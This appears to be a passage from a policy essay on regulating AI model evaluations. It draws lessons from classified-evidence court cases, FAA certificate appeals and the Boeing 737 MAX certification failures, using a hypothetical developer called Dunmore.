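Some findings depend on classified information, such as which step in making a weapon foreign governments have failed to complete. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not require the government to reveal the classified evidence. In a separate 2012 case, a court criticised the Treasury for not trying to give a charity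 an unclassified summary or to let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence.

These methods would help an AI developer too, but engineers couldn't fix a model using only a summary such as "the model assists with biological weapons." Khan notes that the clearances and channels for using classified data in AI evaluations don't yet exist in usable form. Sexton points out that a private evaluator would have more trouble getting such data than a government one.

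Much of the dispute can probably stay unclassified. If officials give the developer the prompts, its staff can check whether its model produces the reported answers. The secret part is usually why an answer matters. A panel of cleared experts, including one the developer chose, could decide whether it does and publish the conclusion without the reasons. This is less fair than an open hearing, but much better than asking the developer to accept an official's word.

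### Appeals in aviation

American aviation law has a good way to separate danger from urgency. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends or revokes a certificate, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency. The appeal normally puts the order on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately, but the holder has 48 hours to dispute whether there is an emergency. The board must rule on that dispute within five days and on the whole appeal within 60. The losing side can then usually go to a federal appeals court.

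An AI law could copy most of this. If Dunmore accepted that its filters need another test but denied that the danger is too urgent for a hearing, it could get a decision on the urgency within a week. The appeal board would need its own technical staff, because judges in Washington, like those in Luxembourg, check whether an official had good evidence but don't run tests.

This appeal protects people who already hold a certificate. A manufacturer still waiting for approval of a new aircraft normally has to satisfy the FAA's engineers before the aircraft can enter service.

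### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work because it has too few engineers to do it all. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly this can go wrong. The plane's MCAS software could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing let the software move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned, but some FAA officials who needed to know never learned of the change.

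Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A U.S. House committee later found no evidence that Boeing had shared this test result with the FAA.

In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but kept the planes flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the planes the next day and many other countries followed, but the FAA did not ground them until 13 March. It allowed them to carry passengers again 20 months later.

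An AI regulator that relied on developers' own staff, or on evaluators whom developers pay, could make the same mistakes. The regulator should repeat some of the tests itself and require a new assessment when a developer changes the model or its safeguards. Evaluators should also be able to report a bad result to the regulator without the developer's permission. After the crashes, Congress made it illegal to interfere with the company employees who certify aircraft for the FAA.

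The FAA's decision to keep the planes flying is an equally important warning. The agency had an estimate of the danger and judged that the planes could fly until a repair was ready. A regulator will be tempted to make the same decision when a developer promises to fix a model's safeguards a few weeks after launch.

### Where the comparisons fail

An evaluator can repeat many AI tests in days, whereas a drug trial can take years and an aircraft redesign even longer. This makes it much easier to demand a fair retest. There is also less excuse for an official to ban a model for months over one disputed test, or for a developer to release it without a retest.

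AI test results also go out of date faster. The FDA requires a drug to have a standard identity, strength and quality during a trial, so that the result applies to the product on sale. Dunmore can change its filters overnight, which could make a failed test obsolete by fixing the problem or make a passed test obsolete by weakening the filters. An attacker might also post a new jailbreak an hour after a model passes. A dispute over a drug or an aircraft can end with a certificate that lasts for years, but whoever decides to release a model should state which changes or new attacks would reopen the decision.

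The people at risk also differ. A patient can discuss a drug's dangers with a doctor and decide to accept them, but the victims of an attack planned with Dunmore 4 may never have used it. A regulator therefore has less reason to let customers decide whether to take the risk.

Aviation regulators learn a great deal from accidents. After the crash in Indonesia, the FAA had wreckage, flight data and an identifiable fault. The first clear proof that an AI model is dangerous could be a catastrophe much larger than a plane crash, so an AI regulator may have to act on a disputed test before it has any accident to study.
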